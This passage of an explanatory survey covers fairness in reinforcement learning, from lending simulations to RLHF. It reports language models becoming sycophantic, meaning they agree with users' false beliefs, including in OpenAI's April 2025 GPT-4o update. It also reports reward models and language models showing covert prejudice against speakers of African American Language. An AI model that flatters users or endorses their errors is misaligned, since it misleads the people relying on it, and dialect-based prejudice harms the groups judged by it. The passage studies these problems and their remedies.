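Palit and colleagues recommend penalising the wealth gap and describe the cost as modest, although it is about a third of the bank's profit. A more serious problem is that borrowers in Eutopia lose nothing when they default, so lending too much can hurt the bank but never the borrower. The active harm that Liu and colleagues warned about therefore cannot occur there. The penalty's success also depended on using the performative agent. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty overcorrected so much that women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

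### Can a fairer policy also cost the bank less?

In all these comparisons, fairness reduced the bank's profit or left it about the same. But *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a bank can gain from lending to more people in a disadvantaged group. It gains for much the same reason that the patient bank made an unprofitable first loan.

Lending to someone slightly below the break-even point costs the bank almost nothing today. If that person repays, they become more likely to repay the next loan as a result, and that loan can then earn a profit. If the bank refuses them, it earns nothing in either round.

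The researchers tested this idea by simulating 500,000 applicants based on the same 2003 credit scores. A default cost the bank five times what a repayment earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. A refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50 points. The bank maximised a mixture of its own results and fairness, with a weight on fairness between 0 and 1. Fairness meant reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group.

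| Score gained from a repayment | Fairness weights that were too low | Cut-off for Black applicants at the lowest good weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

A weight was too low if some higher weight would have helped the bank or the worse-off group after one round without hurting the other. A bank that ignored fairness set the cut-off for Black applicants at about 655. Lowering that cut-off to the values in the table did not change the cut-off for white applicants.

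The result depends on how fairness is defined. When the bank tried to equalise refusal rates, one way was to refuse more white applicants. In that case, it lost more from the white majority than it gained from Black applicants, and ignoring fairness was the cheapest option.

Whether a lending policy seems to work also depends on how the bank measures success. In another simulation, credit scores could never rise, and a default still lowered them by 150 points. Giving fairness more weight led to more loans, more defaults and lower chances of repayment among Black applicants. Yet the bank's decisions became more accurate, because it could correctly refuse people whom its earlier loans had pushed into default. A bank that judged its policy only by accuracy would have counted this as an improvement.

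The comparison is with a bank that bases its policy on today's data. A reinforcement learning agent that values future profit should make some of these loans even without a concern for fairness, so part of the benefit comes from this longer view of profit. The model also covers only one round of changes, and its changes in credit scores are again assumptions.

### How long a fair agent may need to learn

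Another approach is to require fairness at every step of learning. Jabbari and colleagues (2016) proposed that an agent should never be more likely to choose one action than another with a greater long-term reward. The best policy always satisfies this rule, but an agent that is still learning doesn't know which action is better, so it must treat the actions equally until it has good evidence. The researchers proved that the time the agent needs to find even a reasonably good policy can grow exponentially with the number of states.

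An agent might face a chain of ten stages with two possible actions at each. One action leads to the next stage and the other leads back to the start. Every stage gives the same reward, except that the end of the chain may give a larger one. Until the agent gets there, it has no evidence in favour of either action, so under the rule it has to choose at random. Getting ten correct choices in a row takes 2,046 choices on average, and a chain of 20 stages takes about 2.1 million. An agent without the rule could explore systematically and reach the end far sooner.

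Jabbari and colleagues also found an algorithm that avoids this exponential growth by following the rule only approximately, but its running time can still grow exponentially as the agent looks further ahead (as γ approaches 1). The rule also defines the better action by the bank's own reward, so if an agent correctly learns that lending to a poorer group earns less, the rule allows it to refuse that group more often.

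### Credit limits and real lenders

None of the lending agents described above made decisions about real borrowers. Palit and colleagues explain that researchers rely on simulations because standard credit datasets record people's behaviour under a single approval rule, so they can't show how those people would respond to another one. They add that if a rule might harm a group, testing it on real applicants would be hard to justify ethically and could conflict with fair-lending regulation.

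Credit limits are a more practical use for reinforcement learning, because a bank reviews the same customers repeatedly and sees how they handle their existing credit. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez et al., 2023) trained an agent on historical data from a Latin American super-app, which combines many services in one application. For each customer, the agent either raised the credit card limit or left it unchanged. Its reward balanced revenue against provisions, the money a lender sets aside for expected losses. The agent outperformed other strategies, but only in synthetic experiments based on past data.

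*Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare*, a Federal Reserve paper by Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2025), reports that American credit card companies frequently use machine learning to raise limits without a request from the customer (a growing number of other countries prohibit increases that the bank initiates). But machine learning is a much broader category than reinforcement learning. A bank could predict each customer's risk with an ordinary model and then apply a fixed rule, so widespread automation doesn't show that lenders use agents that learn from the results of their own decisions.

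Selective labels are a milder problem with credit limits than with new loans. A customer whose limit stays the same still produces repayment records, although these don't show how the customer would handle a higher limit. The bank could find out by giving small increases to randomly chosen customers in each group, which would risk less than approving random loan applications. Researchers could also track those customers' later credit scores to measure how much extra credit helps or harms each group, instead of assuming a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150.

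## Do the biases of human raters pass into language models?

A bank can measure its reward in money, but the quality of a chatbot's answers has no comparable measure. Developers therefore ask people which answers they prefer, then train the language model to give more answers like those. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its reward is a proxy, like health spending, because the answers raters prefer may not be true or useful.

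### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps:

1. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer.
2. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns to give answers scores that predict the raters' choices.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The second step usually relies on the *Bradley-Terry model* from 1952, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′ with scores r,

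Pr(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y′) − r(x, y)])

If raters split evenly, the two answers get the same score. If 60 percent prefer y, its score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and if 75 percent do, by 1.10.

In the third step, the language model is the agent and its answer is the action. Training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL

The second term is the *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the base model's answer probabilities. KL is the average of ln(new probability / base probability) over the answers the trained model gives. The penalty is useful because the reward model's scores are least reliable for text unlike anything the raters saw. β (beta) is the strength of optimisation, so a large β means a weak penalty. The best possible policy has an exact formula:

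π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its base probability times exp(β × reward), and Z(x) scales the results so they add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy.

### How a slight preference grows

*Sycophancy*, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, is the best-understood case of rater bias. Suppose the base model agrees with such a belief 20 percent of the time and corrects it the other 80 percent. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 percent of comparisons, that answer scores 0.20 higher than the correction. The formula then multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β.

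| β | Model agrees, if 55% of raters prefer agreement | Model agrees, if 55% of raters prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% |

Strong optimisation makes a model behave almost uniformly in the way a slim majority of raters prefer. This happens whichever behaviour they prefer, so a slight preference for correction over agreement almost eliminates agreement.

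Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general rule for the ideal policy. Let g be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

rate after training − rate before = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, describes the base model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have a higher exponential weight, exp(β r), than those that don't. Training increases a behaviour exactly when this is so. The change also equals

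p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. With β = 10 in the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.44 − 1) / 2.29 = 0.45, which takes agreement from 20 to 65 percent. The factor p(1 − p) protects a base model that rarely makes the mistake. If it agreed only 0.1 percent of the time, the same preference would raise the rate to just 0.7 percent.

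Because the weight is exponential, a few answers with very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose the base model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Most corrections score 0, but one in twenty is explained well enough to score 3. At β = 1, agreement rises to 58 percent, but at β = 2 it falls to 26 percent. Average scores reliably predict the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

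### Do raters and reward models prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 human comparisons collected by Anthropic to see whether raters preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, and used these labels to predict the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

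The researchers then wrote prompts that stated 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so some of their errors probably reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for agreement.

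Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta present the main counter-evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

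The gaps for false claims about morality or personal relationships varied widely between datasets: 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters evidently don't all favour flattery, and the result depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. But even a weak average preference can lead to sycophancy, because the formula applies to each prompt separately and strong optimisation can magnify a small difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons, so their study doesn't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

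Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on prompts containing a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree with the mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then used *best-of-N* selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As N rose, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

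The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain than the theorem. The two sets of instructions may have produced different tones as well as different opinions, and a reward model may simply give higher scores to an encouraging style. The reward models also had at most about 7 billion weights, while companies often use much larger ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

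The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main reward scores an agreeing answer 0.3 lower than a correction, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.4 higher. If the main reward has 80 percent of the weight, the agreeing answer scores 0.16 lower overall. If the two rewards have equal weight, it scores 0.05 higher. With β = 10 and a base rate of 20 percent, the model agrees 5 percent of the time in the first case and 29 percent in the second, although nobody's preferences have changed.

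The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released it. Users' approval is a poor way to check a model that has learned to win approval. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when other test results look good.

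OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days before that account, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Both explanations fit the theory, but neither statement includes an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs reward from the effects of the update's other changes, which involved memory and newer data. Memory can increase sycophancy without any further training, and an audit of raters would not detect that cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

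### Dialect and group opinions

Raters' preferences can also disadvantage a group of users. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules of grammar and pronunciation to translate everything from White Mainstream English into AAL. An accurate reward model should still score the better answer higher.

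All 17 reward models were less accurate on text in African American Language (AAL), by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in White Mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave the PIN higher when the request was in AAL.

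The models also scored the White Mainstream English version of an answer above the AAL version, even when the user's prompt was in AAL. Training on such a reward would steer AAL speakers' conversations towards White Mainstream English. It is unclear whether they would object, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

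The translations are a weakness of the test. AAL-speaking students rated the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness on average, so the reward models may partly have been penalising odd sentences. On 2,365 pairs of texts translated by people, six models scored White Mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. But those texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, whereas reward models normally score responses to prompts. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general bias against AAL.

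In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared how seven reward models scored possible answers to opinion surveys with how 60 groups of Americans answered them. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be the same. The best matches were with people from the South and those with less formal education. This consistency matters because a language model learns from which answers score higher, not from the absolute scores.

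Neither study traces these patterns to particular raters. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the data used to train reward models, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. But developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it can also inherit values and prejudices from that model's training text.

### Whose preferences count

Mire and colleagues note that little is publicly known about who rates the answers in most reward datasets. Even a representative group would not solve the problem, because developers usually combine all the raters' choices into one reward. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful qualifications. If the base model uses both styles equally, the formula with β = 10 produces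 direct answers 98 percent of the time.

The comparisons also leave out information that could help resolve such conflicts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a rater can't say why one answer is better, by how much, or whether the choice reflects personal taste or a view of the public good.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the fair makeup of a group of raters depends on their role. If raters stand in for the model's designers, one would expect them to resemble the designers. If they have the authority to decide how the model should behave, leaving groups out is unfair in itself. Even proportional representation may not be enough, since a very small minority might deserve more influence than its numbers would give it.

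Some recorded choices may not be preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any stable opinion. The researchers removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two datasets of human feedback. The majority's judgement of whether something was harmful then changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Chance may explain some of the changed majorities, because removing raters leaves fewer opinions per prompt. But the researchers found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, which carelessness alone would not explain.

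### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's judgement may also vary from hour to hour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who rate disturbing material under pressure may start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose raters make 20 percent of their choices in this state, and being in it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the validating answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, which gives that answer a reward advantage of 0.12. With β = 10, training multiplies its odds by 3.3.

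Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift, because they would err in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence that it has affected any model.

Studies of simpler tasks do show that people's labelling can change as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used records of people labelling 200 images each. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at the start and between 1.7 and 1.9 times in later batches, which may mean they were labelling with less thought.

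This kind of fatigue doesn't necessarily create a bias. If raters prefer an answer 70 percent of the time when alert but choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, they will choose that answer 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 percent of the time overall. The reward becomes weaker but still favours the same answer. A distressed rater who consistently prefers validation is a more serious problem, and these studies didn't test for that.

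### What reduces rater bias

Defenders of human feedback can reply that it also removes harmful behaviour, and that developers can measure and correct raters' biases. The theory supports the first point, because training suppresses behaviour that earns low reward. Experiments show that human feedback can both reduce and increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to agree with users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeated mistakes and biased feedback on users' work became more common. Some sycophancy was present before that training began, so raters were not its only source.

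It is also practical to measure these biases. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking raters the same question in a later session, with the wording or the order of the answers changed. Under Shapira and colleagues' theory, the comparisons to examine for sycophancy are those between an answer that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it.

To correct a biased reward, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

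λ = (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)

The penalty applies only when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the 55 percent example, it is 0.20, which cancels the reward advantage and returns agreement to the base model's 20 percent. The paper proves that, of all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, the policy trained with this penalty stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the base model already had.

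They did not test this exact correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Any such penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement, even when an answer only implies it. A strongly optimised model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues also reduced sycophancy with a simpler method. Before the conversation that the reward model scored, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-N selection with this reward model gave less sycophantic answers than selection with the original. They also tried an ideal reward that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones. Because selection can only return a good answer if the model produces one, even this reward left sycophantic answers for about 25 percent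 of the hardest misconceptions when used to choose from 4,096 answers by a model instructed to be sycophantic. Claude 2's reward model left them for about 75 percent.

AI judges used in place of human raters can also be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring instructions for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some instructions rewarded agreement anyway. Those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small language model with these instructions and other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time and the second 36.9 percent. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps, so optimisation amplified the judge's bias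 too. Because the researchers deliberately chose values likely to encourage sycophancy, the experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

There is less evidence for remedies that address whose preferences count. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters and a better balance between true and false claims in the data, but didn't train a model to test either change. Elle tried prompting reward models to adopt a particular group's point of view and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases. More examples of AAL might make reward models more accurate, but Mire and colleagues warn that adding them would not remove racial biases a model learned in pretraining.

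## How much of a language model's earlier training survives reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model that already has habits, and the RLHF formula carries them into the result. For a choice between two answers, the formula becomes

odds after training = base odds × [p / (1 − p)]^β

where p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer and β is the strength of optimisation. If raters split evenly, the part in brackets equals 1, so the base model's own odds persist unchanged, however strong the optimisation.

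### How a view can disappear

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the first answer and 40 percent the second. The formula gives these results for the first answer:

| Base model gives it | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 10 | If raters had split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1.5% | 37% | 1% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% | 90% |

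Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term *preference collapse* for training that leaves a minority's preference with almost no influence. The table shows that this can result from strong optimisation, as in the earlier example of direct and carefully qualified answers, or from a lopsided base model. With β = 1, training an even base model reproduces the raters' split exactly, but a lopsided base model can outweigh the raters' preferences, as in the top row, where the answer that most raters prefer almost never appears.

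Xiao and colleagues study the lopsided case and show that the problem remains even if the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with another from the same family doesn't solve it. To see how lopsided real models are, they had two small language models write two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other.

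This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it seems. The researchers suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens* (words or pieces of words). If each token has a probability of one half, an answer that is ten tokens longer is 1,024 times less likely. But the same opinion can be worded in many ways, and its total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. A model could therefore give one wording of an opinion a much higher probability than one wording of a different opinion, and still produce both opinions equally often.

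As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − ln π(y | x)

The ideal policy is then proportional to exp(r) and no longer depends on the base model. If raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, the policy produces those answers in the same ratio. However, the base model also keeps answers grammatical, and without it the policy would give some probability to nonsense. The practical version therefore applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the base model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. Llama's answers also became more than twice as long.

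Matching the proportions of raters' preferences makes sense for matters of taste, such as whether answers should be direct or cautious, but less sense for facts. If 55 percent of raters prefer a correction and 45 percent prefer agreement with a user's false belief, a model that matches those proportions will agree with the user 45 percent of the time. Strong optimisation would nearly eliminate that error.

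### Reward models have a base model too

Pretraining can influence the result through the reward model even when the base model is not in the formula. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for each possible one-word answer.

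In earlier work with this question, a reward model based on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and one based on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. To see whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency* (achieving individual goals, as in "success" and "ability") and *communion* (relationships with others, as in "family" and "friendship"). Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed in 27 versions that asked for the worst thing.

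Among the ten highest-scoring answers, communion words outnumbered agency words for both Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but by a wider margin for Gemma. Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models underneath. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way after pretraining alone, in the probabilities they gave to these words. The researchers also turned the RLHF formula around. For any two language models, it is possible to calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second:

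r(x, y) = (1/β) ln [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + constant

Without weighting, the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities gives extreme scores to words that neither model would say. If one model gives a meaningless string a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the logarithm is 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which makes the string's score practically zero. If Gemma answers "Love" 60 percent of the time and Llama 20 percent, the weighted score for "Love" is 0.4 × ln(20/60) = −0.44. The researchers made 21 comparisons between real Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every comparison, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

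To test whether human preferences can overcome this inheritance, the researchers trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma version learned to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama version moved towards "families" and "marriages". In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that didn't close the gap for reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values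 too.

Comparisons between chatbot answers probably contain little information about whether love is greater than freedom, so inherited values may be unusually hard to shift on this question. One-word answers are also far from ordinary use, although the researchers cite early evidence of similar patterns in longer answers. They measured reward models' scores and did not measure the behaviour of chatbots trained on those scores.

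If the pattern does carry over, the base model influences the result twice, through the starting odds and through the reward model. Suppose the base model outputs "Love" twice as often as "Freedom", raters are evenly split between the two, and the reward model has inherited a small bias that scores "Love" 0.1 higher. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of "Love" by e, or about 2.7, which raises its share from 67 percent to 84 percent.

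### Prejudice that raters don't see

Inherited values matter more when they affect how a model judges people. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. They adapted a method in which sociolinguists play recordings of two dialects and ask listeners to describe the speakers. The model reads a tweet in African American Language (AAL), which these researchers call African American English, followed by words such as "tends to be". It then reads the same message in standard American English. For each adjective that could come next, the researchers calculate

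association = average of ln [Pr(adjective | AAL) / Pr(adjective | standard English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2 percent after the AAL version and 1 percent after the standard one, its association with AAL is ln 2 = 0.69. The text never mentions race, so the researchers call prejudice found this way *covert*. They measured *overt* prejudice by naming the group.

The two tests gave opposite results for GPT-4. The adjectives it most associated with African Americans when they were named included "intelligent" and "brilliant", while those it most associated with AAL included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also tended to match AAL speakers to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7 percent of AAL speakers and 62.1 percent of standard English speakers.

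To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with the later GPT-3.5. They rated each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| How the model learns of the person's background | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The text names the group | −0.22 | 1.05 |
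| Only the dialect indicates it | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between overt and covert stereotypes grew from 0.9 to 2.1 points because the overt ones improved greatly. The small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. But this comparison is between two commercial models that may have differed in other ways.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test, measuring Llama 3 8B's associations before and after training it on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They tried three methods: RLOO, which uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, and DPO and ORPO, which learn directly from the raters' comparisons. None meaningfully changed the covert associations, although the overt ones changed more easily.

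DPO can change a model without making it less prejudiced. On paired tweets, the associations of personality traits with AAL rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Because nearly all the traits moved by a similar amount, the model still associated the same kinds of traits with each dialect. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 example answers before applying DPO, the average change dropped to 0.053. They conclude that such fine-tuning makes existing biases more rigid, which fits the earlier finding that heavy fine-tuning can leave a model with less to gain from reinforcement learning.

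They also translated the preference data into AAL, in case the models needed more AAL data, but the original pattern largely persisted. None of these datasets rewarded the model for judging speakers of different dialects equally. The experiment shows that ordinary feedback doesn't remove covert prejudice as a side effect. A reward aimed directly at the prejudice might do better.

Hofmann and colleagues think covert prejudice survives because people rarely notice it. Developers filter openly racist text out of the training data, and raters reject openly racist answers, but neither step targets prejudice that depends on dialect. A rater who sees one answer to one applicant can't tell that the model would have judged the same words differently in another dialect. The reward therefore doesn't correct the difference, and the trained model keeps the base model's odds of giving each answer.

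Pretraining data may contribute by containing too much prejudice and too little AAL. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues, who found that AAL made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets. Automatic quality and toxicity filters had removed a disproportionate amount of it. In their own tests of two newer models, Haq and Saldías found that stating an identity affected the models' answers differently from signalling it through dialect.

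Audits of other recent models have also found dialect bias. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) report that six models with 14 to 70 billion weights systematically preferred standard English, although all had received further training to follow instructions. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that bias increases when a model rates two versions of a message together instead of separately. This matters for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to compare candidates directly.

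The problem extends beyond American dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) examined judgements about housing across four varieties of English, including Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found covert bias related to both racial identity and the prestige of the variety. A study described in *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2025) found that models including GPT-5 rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German. An audit of a finished model can't show which stage of training caused its bias, but it does show that the later stages didn't remove it.

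### Does reinforcement learning only amplify what was there?

When developers train models to solve mathematics problems, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Because this training doesn't involve raters, it is a cleaner test of how reinforcement learning affects earlier habits.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models from scratch so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The data included three collections of solved problems with recognisably different formats. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in code, each in its own style, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The models used a mixture of formats before reinforcement learning, but during it they quickly settled on one and largely stopped using the others.

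The format that took over was usually the most accurate one, even if it started out less common. In one run, the model began with 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in the TinyGSM format, then switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. The RLHF formula can explain this if we treat the format as the action and its accuracy as the reward. Suppose TinyGSM answers are right 40 percent of the time and OpenMathInstruct1 answers 30 percent. With β = 50, training multiplies the odds of TinyGSM over OpenMathInstruct1 by exp(50 × 0.1) = 148, raising them from 0.45 to 67.

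But the formula doesn't explain what happened when the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The model began with a similar mixture of formats, and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, yet it ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's format and was less accurate than the other model. Evidently, pretraining had also changed the model in some way that didn't show in the starting mixture. The final format also varied with size, as models with 150 million weights tended to end up using TinyGSM's code, while those with a billion tended to end up using ordinary language.

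Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the chance of success on each try is q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^k

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of tries matters:

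| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 on each try | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 on each try | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much more reliable, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model occasionally solved. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models and six training algorithms. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the base model's work on 25 hard problems that it had rarely solved, they found at least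 one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

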